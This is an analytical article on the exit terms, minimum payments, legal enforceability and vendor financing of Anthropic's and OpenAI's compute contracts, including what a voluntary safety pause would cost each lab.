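Suppose Anthropic no longer needed Amazon's compute from May 2027, with nine years left on the contract. If the minimum is spread evenly, Anthropic would still owe $99 billion. thezvi reports that Anthropic's junior debt trades at around 8.5%. Discounted at that rate, the payments have a present value of about $67 billion, which would be the exit cost if the capacity sat idle. The exit cost would be $34 billion if Anthropic recovered half the value of each payment, and $7 billion if it recovered 90%.

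The result therefore depends mostly on the recovery rate. Reuse should recover the most while customers are waiting for compute, because a lab can then use the chips for inference instead of renting others. Anthropic says demand for its products has consistently exceeded its supply of compute. Resale is less certain, because a lab may need its supplier's permission and prices would fall if several labs tried to sell at once.

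Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, UA.News reports. The lenders financing a $63 billion purchase of TPU equipment for Anthropic seem to have shared this concern. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding balance.

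The size of a contract is a poor guide to the cost of leaving it. At full delivery, Anthropic's annual payments to SpaceXAI will be more than three times its minimum annual payments to Amazon. But after the initial periods, it could leave SpaceXAI for about $9 billion, even if it used none of the chips during the notice period, compared with $67 billion for Amazon.

### Anthropic's deals by exit terms

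The table below sorts the deals that Anthropic named in its October prospectus, using Tom's Hardware's list. Together they are worth about $782–807 billion.

| When Anthropic can leave | Deals | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a default or the supplier's serious breach; for Microsoft, also if a tranche doesn't arrive | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | $430.6 billion | 53–55% |
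| Only if the supplier breaches the contract or delivers late | Nscale, part of Lambda | Up to $51.0 billion | 6–7% |
| As above, or if Lambda doesn't secure the site in time | Rest of Lambda | $34.9 billion | 4% |
| On 90 days' notice after early 2027 | SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 15% |
| Only after AMD's serious breach; unknown for the TPU capacity. Neither has a fixed price | AMD, later TPU capacity | $145–170 billion | 19–21% |

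A little over half the total is firm from the start, and the share rises to about two thirds if Nscale and Lambda deliver on time.

In September's draft, 80% of the $518 billion was firm, all of it under contracts with the same four suppliers. Those contracts had grown by $17 billion by late October, but the firm share fell because the other deals Anthropic had added or enlarged were cancelable, conditional or not yet priced. The firm 80% included both the Broadcom leases, which Anthropic can't cancel, and the Google and Amazon contracts, under which it can use less but must still pay at least the minimum.

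Other published totals also mix firm and cancelable deals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and notes that Anthropic owes much of it regardless of use. A quarter of the $475 billion is for the SpaceXAI agreement, which Anthropic can end by giving notice. That agreement also accounts for $37 billion of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimated for the five largest deals. Together, the other four would cost about $66 billion a year on average, which Anthropic couldn't avoid by giving notice.

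The firm total is probably higher than $431 billion, because Anthropic's own figure of $900.9 billion also seems to include long data-center leases, which tenants usually can't cancel at will.

### Why suppliers want firm payments

Suppliers spend most of their money before a lab pays them, and often make longer commitments than the lab does. In December 2025, Oracle reported $248 billion of leases that had yet to begin, almost all for data centers and cloud capacity and generally lasting 15 to 19 years. Its contract with OpenAI runs for about five years. A firm contract covers Oracle's rent for that period, but Oracle has to find more business to cover the rest. CoreWeave reported in its 2025 prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts, which generally have take-or-pay terms. Its customers typically prepaid 15–25% of a contract's value.

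Firm terms also make a supplier's accounts look stronger. Under American accounting rules, a supplier can include a guaranteed minimum in its backlog, but generally not for any period in which the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2 trillion combined backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Weaker terms put a supplier's revenue at risk. SpaceX earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single customer, reportedly Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and from early 2027 that customer can leave with three months' notice.

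Anthropic wants firm payments from its own customers for similar reasons. Kahn reports that it has been offering businesses lower prices for signing non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to come, less than 3% of its firm commitments to the four suppliers in the first row of the table.

The economists Scott Masten and Keith Crocker explained the logic of take-or-pay in *Efficient Adaptation in Long-Term Contracts* (1985), a study of natural gas. When a pipeline company refuses gas it agreed to buy, the producer must sell it elsewhere or leave it in the ground. Masten and Crocker argued that a well-chosen minimum payment makes the buyer bear the producer's loss, so the buyer refuses gas only when someone else values it more. If the contract price is $5 and the producer could get $4 elsewhere, the buyer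 should owe about $1 for each unit it refuses. If nobody else could use the gas, the buyer should owe close to $5. Minimum payments should therefore be highest where the seller has the fewest alternatives.

Some of Anthropic's contracts fit this theory. SpaceX could use its Nvidia chips for its own models, and it accepted, or even requested, an easy exit. Broadcom's TPUs suit fewer customers, and Anthropic can't cancel those leases. But Google could also use its TPUs for its own models, and it still obtained a firm seven-year minimum. Bargaining power may explain this better. Companies that control scarce infrastructure can demand long commitments in return for access, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out. Suppliers may also expect the shortage to end before the contracts do, which would leave them with fewer alternative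 customers in the later years.

When a minimum payment is larger than what the supplier would lose if the lab left, both sides can gain by ending the contract early. Suppose a lab owes $11 billion for capacity it no longer wants, and the supplier could rent that capacity to someone else for $8 billion. The supplier would lose only $3 billion if the lab left, so any settlement between $3 billion and $11 billion would leave both better off than if the lab paid in full and the capacity sat idle. The lab's exit cost may therefore be lower than the minimum payment, provided other customers want the compute.

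### How courts treat take-or-pay terms

US courts generally won't enforce a penalty, which is a payment for breach of contract set far above any reasonable estimate of the loss. But they have usually enforced take-or-pay terms. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a gas buyer could perform its contract either by taking the gas or by paying for it. A buyer that pays without taking the gas hasn't broken the contract, so the rule against penalties doesn't apply.

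Take-or-pay terms are slightly more open to challenge under English law. In *M&J Polymers v Imerys Minerals* (2008), the High Court held that the penalty rule could in principle apply to such a term. It still enforced the term because the two companies had negotiated it freely and had commercial reasons for it.

A seller that sues for breach normally can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, for example by finding another buyer. This rule, often called the duty to mitigate, generally doesn't apply when the seller is claiming an agreed payment. So Google could probably collect Anthropic's full shortfall and also rent the unused capacity to someone else, unless their contract gives Anthropic credit for that income.

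Damages after a default can be different for leases. Under the commercial code that most American states have adopted, a lessor that leases the equipment to a comparable new customer can claim the present value of the remaining rent minus the present value of the new rent, which is nearly the same as the exit-cost formula above. But the companies can agree on a different measure of damages in the lease, and Anthropic's leases with Broadcom may well include one.

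Most of these rules developed in disputes over gas, chemicals and ordinary equipment. Judges would have to decide how far the rules apply to cloud computing, which is a service rather than a physical product.

### Stopping for safety reasons or because the law requires it

Neither lab has made public a compute contract that is known to excuse the buyer if it stops for safety reasons. Anthropic's disclosed exit terms cover breach, default, late delivery, the lack of a site and, in the SpaceXAI contract, termination by notice, but they don't list a worrying test result as a ground for exit. General contract law is unlikely to help, since it mostly excuses a company for events outside its control, and a voluntary pause is the company's own decision.

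Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This legal status gives the board more freedom to pause development, but it doesn't reduce what the company owes Google or Broadcom.

A legal ban could give a lab a better argument for not paying, depending on what the government banned. If a law limited only the size of training runs, Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers and could still pay, so a court would probably hold it to the minimum payment. If the government shut down a data center, the cloud company could no longer provide the capacity, and Anthropic would have a good case for not paying for it. Equipment leases are harder to escape because the lessee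 may have to keep paying whatever happens to the chips.

A gas case offers some support for excusing a buyer whose use of a product becomes unlawful or impractical. In *International Minerals v. Llano* (1985), a potash company in New Mexico had to change its production process to comply with a new air-pollution rule, and then needed much less gas. A federal appeals court excused it from its take-or-pay minimum, but the company's contract lowered the minimum if it could not take the gas for reasons beyond its control. A lab without similar wording in its contract would have a weaker case, and courts have generally been unwilling to excuse gas buyers merely because demand had fallen.

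The labs' contracts may contain such wording without outsiders knowing. American securities rules let companies black out details in the contracts they file if those details are not material to investors and the company treats them as confidential. In a cloud agreement between Google and the software company Block.one, for example, asterisks replace the confidential passages. Summaries in a prospectus can also leave out important terms. SpaceX's prospectus mentioned the 90-day notice period in its agreements with Anthropic but not the initial six months that Musk described a week later.

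## How firm the commitments have proved in practice

Several of the largest AI infrastructure plans have shrunk or fallen through since 2025. This supports the argument that compute commitments don't lock buyers in, because buyers can loosen them when they need to. But most of the plans that shrank had no signed minimum, and in several cases the buyer was still expanding and bought compute elsewhere.

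### Nvidia's $100 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed. The companies had signed only a letter of intent, and in December Nvidia's finance chief confirmed that they still had no final agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. Around the start of February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was rethinking the plan. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that it was "never a commitment", Asianet Newsable reports.

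Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's shares instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The money reportedly did not depend on how many Nvidia systems OpenAI installed. The 10-gigawatt plan remains a letter of intent, and OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

The $100 billion in the Nvidia deal was money that Nvidia planned to give OpenAI, although people often cite the deal as a case of an OpenAI commitment shrinking. OpenAI lost up to $70 billion of possible funding, and its bills stayed the same. Oracle said at the time that the Nvidia deal had "zero impact" on its own financial relationship with OpenAI. If anything, the episode suggests that a lab's funding can disappear more easily than its obligations.

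### OpenAI's spending target

In February 2026, OpenAI lowered its public figure for compute spending from about $1.4 trillion over eight years to about $600 billion by 2030. Both figures were OpenAI's own plans, so it could change them without asking a supplier. In the same month, it added $100 billion to its contract with Amazon.

The cut didn't last. In a private presentation for a computing deal in July, OpenAI put compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion, 43% above February's target, although Stan cautions that the two figures may not cover the same things. OpenAI assumed that its revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and projected that it would burn $278 billion of cash over the period, down from the $305 billion projected in May. Stan explains that spending can rise while cash burn falls because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction.

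### From owner to customer

OpenAI first hoped to own data centers. After the Stargate announcement in January 2025, its employees looked for American sites that could each support 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Executives discussed making Stargate a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. They dropped the idea because borrowing would have cost OpenAI much more than it cost established companies, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of reporting by The Information. Lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

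OpenAI could freely drop its plan to build because it had made no binding promise. It replaced the plan with the $300 billion Oracle contract, which is much harder to drop. OpenAI doesn't own the buildings, so it can't slow down by delaying construction or selling them, as an owner could. It kept some of the construction risk, because it and Oracle reportedly share cost overruns and savings.

OpenAI wanted to build a site in Milam County, Texas, that SoftBank wanted to own. As a compromise, each company invested $500 million in January 2026 in SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer that will build and run the site to OpenAI's design.

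### The Abilene expansion

The clearest case of a scaled-back Stargate site in the United States is in Abilene, Texas. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe had discussed expanding the site from about 1.2 to 2 gigawatts since mid-2025, and the Stargate partners included an expansion in the plans they announced that September. Oracle and OpenAI dropped the expansion in March 2026 after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to CNA's *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*.

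The original 1.2 gigawatts of OpenAI's data center went ahead, although some headlines said the project had been canceled. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that the companies had only preliminary agreements for the rest of the capacity. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta as a tenant, reportedly to keep chips from its competitor AMD out of the site. OpenAI's infrastructure chief, Sachin Katti, said that the company "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. A month later, OpenAI announced that it had 10 gigawatts under contract.

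Politics may lead to further cuts. After candidates who favor restrictions on data centers did well in the November 2026 elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for 2027 capacity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). If a supplier can't get a permit and delivers late, OpenAI might be able to leave some contracts without paying, depending on terms it hasn't published.

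### Microsoft's leases

Microsoft has been more willing than the labs to give up capacity. In 2023, it agreed to rent Oracle servers for several years to run Bing's AI features. It declined to renew that contract and spent several months in 2026 switching the servers off, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*, which cites Bloomberg. The servers used older Nvidia chips that no longer met Microsoft's needs. Neither company has published the contract's value. Microsoft let the contract expire, as any customer can, and its newer agreements with Oracle probably continue, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей*.

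Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said in September that customers had renewed or taken over all the chip capacity expiring that quarter at prices 20% higher than before, according to Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026). Most of those chips were at least four years old. This is one company's account of one quarter, and it doesn't show what happened to the servers Microsoft gave up. But if it is typical, a lab that wanted to stop could recover most of its payments by subletting, as long as its contract allowed it.

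The Oracle exit was part of a wider review of Microsoft's contracts with other cloud companies. Microsoft declined to expand a deal with Nscale at a Texas data center, an expansion that would have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale, according to Infobae's *Microsoft deja de utilizar servidores de Oracle* (2026). It also asked the neocloud IREN to change a network design. IREN then delayed capacity worth more than $4 billion a year, moving delivery from the end of 2026 to January, and possibly to late February. If Microsoft pays only for delivered capacity, each month of delay saves it roughly $330 million, at least temporarily. The review did not shrink Microsoft's total commitments to neoclouds, which rose from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year.

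In early 2025, Microsoft canceled signed leases for several hundred megawatts with at least two data center operators and let letters of intent for more than a gigawatt expire, according to analysts cited in Capacity Media's *Microsoft cancels AI data centre leases amid oversupply concerns*. The analysts thought that Microsoft had ordered too much capacity and was using delays in power and construction to justify the cancellations. Meta had reportedly done the same when it cut back its metaverse spending.

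This is the best evidence for the objection. Data centers often run late, so a buyer that wants to leave a contract may be able to point to a deadline its supplier missed. This works best before delivery, and much of Anthropic's capacity has yet to arrive. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) reports that about $451 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is for leases that had not started by the end of September. Some of those leases also depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. But a lab that decides to pause can't count on its supplier being late that month, and Microsoft had many other data centers to fall back on.

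### Friar's warnings

In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly and annual revenue targets and its goal of one billion weekly users. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had reportedly warned colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. OpenAI disputed this account, saying that its consumer and business sales were doing well and that demand was still rising, according to The Tech Portal.

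OpenAI's run rate grew after that, but in December the Journal reported that growth had stalled since the end of the third quarter, partly because of a weak start for its GPT-6.2 model. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports OpenAI's reply that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter, on a run-rate basis, and that its advertising business was growing quickly. The reply covers the quarter before the reported stall, so it doesn't contradict the report. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

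Friar was reportedly concerned that revenue would grow too slowly, which a deliberate slowdown in AI development could also cause. If she was right, OpenAI could have trouble paying its suppliers even if its revenue did not fall.

### Contracts that grew or held

Signed contracts have held up much better than plans. OpenAI agreed to the Oracle deal in 2025, when it was taking in about $10 billion a year, and December 2026 lists of its commitments still show the deal at $300 billion. Most of the known changes to Anthropic's commitments have been increases. AIStockWire traced $245 billion in contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June 2026.

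On November 20, Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Secures Funding for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract Targets*. It had just raised about $10 billion from new shares and $10 billion from debt. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that the Abilene campus was almost finished and that Oracle expected to start receiving Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks within weeks at its next large Texas site.

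The statement shows that Oracle has the money to build the capacity, though OpenAI still has to find the money to pay for it. Full funding also makes Oracle less likely to fail to deliver, which would have been OpenAI's easiest way out of the commitment.

Oracle has also started to protect itself better. ServerNews reports that the vast majority of Oracle's new contracts involve prepayment, customer-supplied hardware, or something similar. A customer that has paid in advance has less bargaining power because it can no longer threaten to withhold the money.

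### Has any supplier reduced a signed minimum?

There is no well-documented case of a supplier reducing a minimum payment that OpenAI or Anthropic had already signed. A small or recent concession could easily have stayed private, especially at OpenAI, where AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of the company's $730 billion in contracts. A large cut to OpenAI's contract with Oracle would be harder to hide, because JPMorgan estimates that the contract makes up almost half of Oracle's backlog. That backlog grew from $523 billion at the end of November 2025 to $664 billion at the end of August 2026.

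OpenAI has renegotiated other signed terms with Microsoft. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to a cap on the revenue the two companies share and gave up its exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, according to *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026). OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud stayed on the December lists. OpenAI made that commitment in an October 2025 renegotiation, in which Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing business. OpenAI therefore seems to have gained the freedom to use other suppliers partly by promising to buy much more from Microsoft.

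Suppliers sometimes accept far less than a signed minimum, as happened in the American gas industry. By the early 1980s, pipeline companies had signed take-or-pay contracts at high prices because they expected shortages. Demand and market prices then fell, and the pipelines soon faced billions of dollars in claims for gas they hadn't taken. Most producers settled for a small fraction of what they were owed. They could sell the gas elsewhere only at low prices, and they often needed the same pipelines to carry it.

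### When a supplier would accept less

A supplier may accept a lower payment if insisting on the full one could bankrupt its customer. In an American bankruptcy, a company can usually reject contracts it no longer wants. The supplier can then claim damages, but it has to split whatever money is left with the other unsecured creditors.

The most a supplier should give up to avoid that outcome is roughly:

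largest discount = q × (M − V)

M is the amount the lab owes, and q is the probability that the lab fails if the supplier insists on full payment. V is what the supplier would recover after a failure, mostly by renting the capacity to someone else. The formula assumes that the discount is enough to save the lab.

Suppose OpenAI owed Oracle $60 billion for a year and had a 50% chance of failing if it had to pay in full. If Oracle could recover only $30 billion from other customers, it should accept a discount of up to $15 billion. If it could recover $54 billion, it should accept a discount of no more than $3 billion. If other customers would pay $60 billion or more, Oracle would have no financial reason to give a discount.

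When compute is scarce, a supplier may let a lab leave its contract cheaply because someone else wants the capacity, but it has little reason to lower the price. In a glut, leaving is expensive, but the supplier has more reason to offer a discount. In November 2026 the market was still closer to a shortage. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler saw little near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thought that companies focused on renting out compute would be more exposed if supply caught up, because they depend on expensive financing and continued demand.

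OpenAI probably has more leverage over Oracle than over its other big suppliers. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* puts OpenAI's contracts at no more than 37% of Microsoft's commercial backlog and 24% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business, and both companies have large, profitable businesses besides AI. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, which gives it a separate reason to keep OpenAI in business. Oracle has more to lose, but its heavy debts might leave it unable to afford a large discount, even if that were its best option.

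A lab that pauses while it still has plenty of cash would have little leverage to ask for a discount. OpenAI and Anthropic both had large cash reserves in late 2026. Neither could have convincingly claimed that the next year's payments would bankrupt it, so q and the discount would both have been close to zero. A lab would gain leverage only after a long pause had used up much of its cash, or if its suppliers expected that to happen.

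## Suppliers that finance their own customers

Some of the cash that OpenAI and Anthropic hold came from the companies that sell them compute. This is vendor financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money, credit or guarantees that help it buy the supplier's products. Critics call it circular when the money comes back to the supplier as sales. Money a lab has already received makes a slowdown easier, because the lab can use it to cover expenses. But suppliers have also promised money they haven't yet paid, and a lab that slowed down could fail to meet the conditions attached to it.

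### Following the money through one deal

According to AllMind, in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft pays Anthropic for shares, Anthropic uses the cash to pay its Azure bills, and Microsoft records those payments as revenue. Microsoft also buys Nvidia chips to serve customers such as Anthropic, so some of Nvidia's investment returns to Nvidia.

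Microsoft doesn't record its $5 billion investment in Anthropic as a cost, because it received shares in exchange. When Anthropic spends the same $5 billion on Microsoft's computing, Microsoft records it as sales. Microsoft still has to supply the computing, so in effect it has swapped computing for shares in Anthropic.

The supplier's money covers this much of the purchase:

share covered = supplier's investment / purchase commitment

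If both companies invested the full amount, Microsoft's money would cover a sixth of Anthropic's original $30 billion commitment, and the two investments together would cover half. Anthropic's minimum has since risen to $44.9 billion, which lowers the combined share to a third. But the investment comes early, while the payments are spread over six and a half years. At an average of $6.9 billion a year, $15 billion would pay for the first two years.

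The table applies the same formula to other deals. The figures for Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, and include money the two companies have committed but not yet paid.

| Supplier and lab | Supplier's money | Purchase | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | At least $44.9 billion | 33% |
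| Amazon, Anthropic | Up to $33 billion | At least $110 billion | 30% |
| Google, Anthropic | Up to $43 billion | At least $114.5 billion | 38% |
| Broadcom, Anthropic | Up to $42 billion in loans | $125.2 billion lease | 34% |
| AMD, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | More than $20 billion | Up to 25% |
| Amazon, OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |

Most of the shares are close to a third, but they are upper limits. Amazon invested $8 billion of its $33 billion between 2023 and 2025, for example, and Anthropic has presumably spent much of that on earlier computing. Anthropic may also buy more than its minimums.

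The money a supplier invests in a customer can return to it quickly. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to reported figures collected by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI that year than the roughly $13 billion it had promised to invest in the company since 2019.

Suppliers also profit when a lab's valuation rises. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, about twice what it had invested by the end of 2025.

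### Investments released in stages

In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if the companies met certain milestones. Paul Smalera of Augment Markets describes these as commercial milestones, which is a vague term. Amazon's quarterly report gives more detail. According to capefearadvisors' summary of it, Amazon gave Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, and Amazon has an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds. By October, $15 billion of the promised money remained, which is probably the credit facility.

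If so, Anthropic could stop training new models and still borrow from Amazon, as long as it kept accepting the capacity. If it asked Amazon to hold back deliveries, it would lose access to the credit, at least for a time. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock-market listing, or around May 2029, so a long delay could make Anthropic permanently lose any credit that had not yet become available.

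Google has committed another $20 billion to Anthropic, tied to performance targets that neither company has described in detail. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Google and AMD tie part of their funding to lease obligations or to their equipment going into service. During a pause, Anthropic could meet equipment targets by continuing to install TPUs, but it might miss revenue targets. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Some customers would presumably have used older models if newer ones weren't available, so a pause wouldn't remove 80% of revenue, but it could easily slow growth.

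Anthropic could afford to lose both Amazon's $15 billion and Google's $20 billion. Together they equal about a quarter of the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit that Anthropic had at the end of September, before it raised $81 billion from its listing.

Amazon also plans to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*. When the companies announced the deal in February 2026, press reports said that Amazon would invest $15 billion at the start and $35 billion later, and that a stock-market listing was among the possible conditions for the second payment. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. If those reports were right, a slowdown that made investors less interested in OpenAI could delay the second payment even if OpenAI kept buying from Amazon.

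Nvidia's original $100 billion plan, which tied the money to new installations, would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to keep expanding.

### AMD's warrants

AMD gave OpenAI warrants instead of cash. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and OpenAI's lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets several conditions that OpenAI must meet before it can use them:

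- OpenAI earns the first shares after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and can earn all of them only by buying six gigawatts. Purchases by approved third parties, such as cloud companies, also count.
- AMD's share price must reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last group of shares.
- OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise each group.

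AMD blacked out the detailed schedule, so outsiders don't know how many shares go with each gigawatt.

OpenAI's contract with AMD is firm only for the first gigawatt. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to encourage it to buy the other five gigawatts, and the two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes.

The discount could be nearly half the price of the chips. AMD gave Meta a similar warrant in February 2026, and Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* values the two warrants together at about $170 billion, using a share price of around $540. OpenAI's half would be worth about $86 billion, while six gigawatts of computing hardware would cost about $180 billion. But OpenAI couldn't collect all of its shares at $540, because the last ones require a share price of $600.

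Suppose the shares were spread evenly over the six gigawatts. Each gigawatt would cost OpenAI $30 billion and earn it shares worth $14 billion. If OpenAI decided not to buy the next one, it would save $30 billion but give up the shares, for a net saving of $16 billion. The warrant would therefore cut the saving from stopping by nearly half. Unlike a minimum payment, the warrant can't make OpenAI pay for chips it doesn't want.

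A temporary pause wouldn't cancel OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares. OpenAI will lose any shares it hasn't earned by October 5, 2030, or sooner if AMD ends the supply contract because OpenAI breached it. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't earned any shares. It therefore had about four years to buy six gigawatts, and a one-year pause would leave it about three years.

The share-price targets would create a different risk if every large lab slowed down. AMD's share price would probably fall, and OpenAI could then fail to receive shares even for chips it had already bought. If only OpenAI slowed down, AMD could still reach the targets by selling chips to others.

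Other chipmakers have copied this kind of deal. Marvell gave Google warrants for a stake worth up to $12.2 billion, and Qualcomm gave Amazon warrants as part of a $60 billion chip deal, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. The article says that Meta's AMD warrant has no share-price targets, but AMD's filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, lists targets of up to $600 for Meta's warrant too.

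### OpenAI's loan to Cerebras

With Cerebras, a much smaller chipmaker, the customer finances the supplier. OpenAI has lent Cerebras $1 billion and signed a purchase contract worth nearly 40 times Cerebras' 2025 revenue. It also received warrants to buy Cerebras shares.

A small company needs cash to build that much capacity, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in providing it. But OpenAI could lose money on the loan if it slows down. Cerebras depends so heavily on this one contract that it might be unable to repay if OpenAI stopped buying, and its shares would fall. On December 4, 2026, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, Cerebras's shares fell 17.7%, more than those of any other large OpenAI supplier, which lowered the potential value of OpenAI's warrants.

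These losses would be small for OpenAI. The loan is less than 1% of the cash on its balance sheet.

### Leased chips and Broadcom's guarantee

The first special-purpose vehicle that leases TPUs to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt. The Paypers reports that a business of the investment firm Apollo set it up under the project name Big Sky and raised the money in three layers. Banks bought about $6 billion of the safest notes, which pay only one percentage point more than US government debt. About $24 billion came from a second senior layer. Before the deal closed, Smalera reported that the junior layer, which takes the first losses if the chips lose value, would be $4.5 billion.

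Anthropic had no credit rating, as the trade publication Capacity notes, so it could hardly have borrowed at that rate on its own. The rate was low because Broadcom agreed to protect the senior lenders. Broadcom's filing limits that protection to $29 billion, while Capacity puts the figure at about $31 billion. Most accounts say Broadcom promised to cover losses on the chips, but The Paypers says it promised to cover interest.

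A second vehicle will borrow $63 billion, of which about $43.5 billion is senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). As a formula, Broadcom's guarantee to this vehicle's lenders is:

Broadcom's payment = max(0, 0.725 × D − S)

If the outstanding balance were $60 billion, Broadcom would have to ensure that the lenders recovered $43.5 billion. It would pay $13.5 billion if the equipment sold for $30 billion, and nothing if it sold for $43.5 billion or more. UA.News puts the most Broadcom could owe at about $43 billion once the equipment is running.

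Broadcom therefore pays only if Anthropic misses its payments and the chips sell for too little. Anthropic could stop every training run and leave the chips idle without triggering the guarantee, as long as it kept paying rent.

Missing payments would have much worse consequences. Certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease obligations due at once, according to Business Standard. They could also limit Anthropic's use of Broadcom's $42 billion in convertible notes just when it most needed credit. The leases therefore give Anthropic a strong reason to avoid any slowdown that might exhaust its cash, but little reason to avoid one it can afford.

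Broadcom could lose a great deal if Anthropic failed. Its two guarantees total up to $72 billion, and the notes could raise that to $114 billion, though Broadcom may pass some of the notes to a financing partner. It projects about $115 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2027 financial year. Its losses would be largest if the whole industry slowed at the same time, because few companies would then want used TPUs.

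Google provides similar support for buildings. According to Epoch AI, five companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's TPUs, and Google has agreed to help under certain conditions if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

### Which slowdowns would break the conditions?

None of the published conditions requires a lab to train or release a new model. Most depend on whether the lab keeps adding capacity, and a few depend on revenue. The table lists these two kinds separately, although a long enough pause could affect both.

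| Arrangement | If the lab stops adding capacity | If the lab adds capacity but its revenue disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's $15 billion for Anthropic | Unopened credit stays closed | No known effect |
| Google's $20 billion for Anthropic | Possible loss, if the targets concern equipment | Possible loss, if the targets concern revenue |
| Amazon's later payment to OpenAI | No known effect | Possible delay, if it depends on a listing |
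| AMD's warrants for OpenAI | Remaining shares do not vest | No direct effect |
| Broadcom's notes for Anthropic | Less new rent to cover with notes | Interest rises from 9% to 13% |
| Broadcom's guarantees | No effect while Anthropic pays rent | No effect while Anthropic pays rent |

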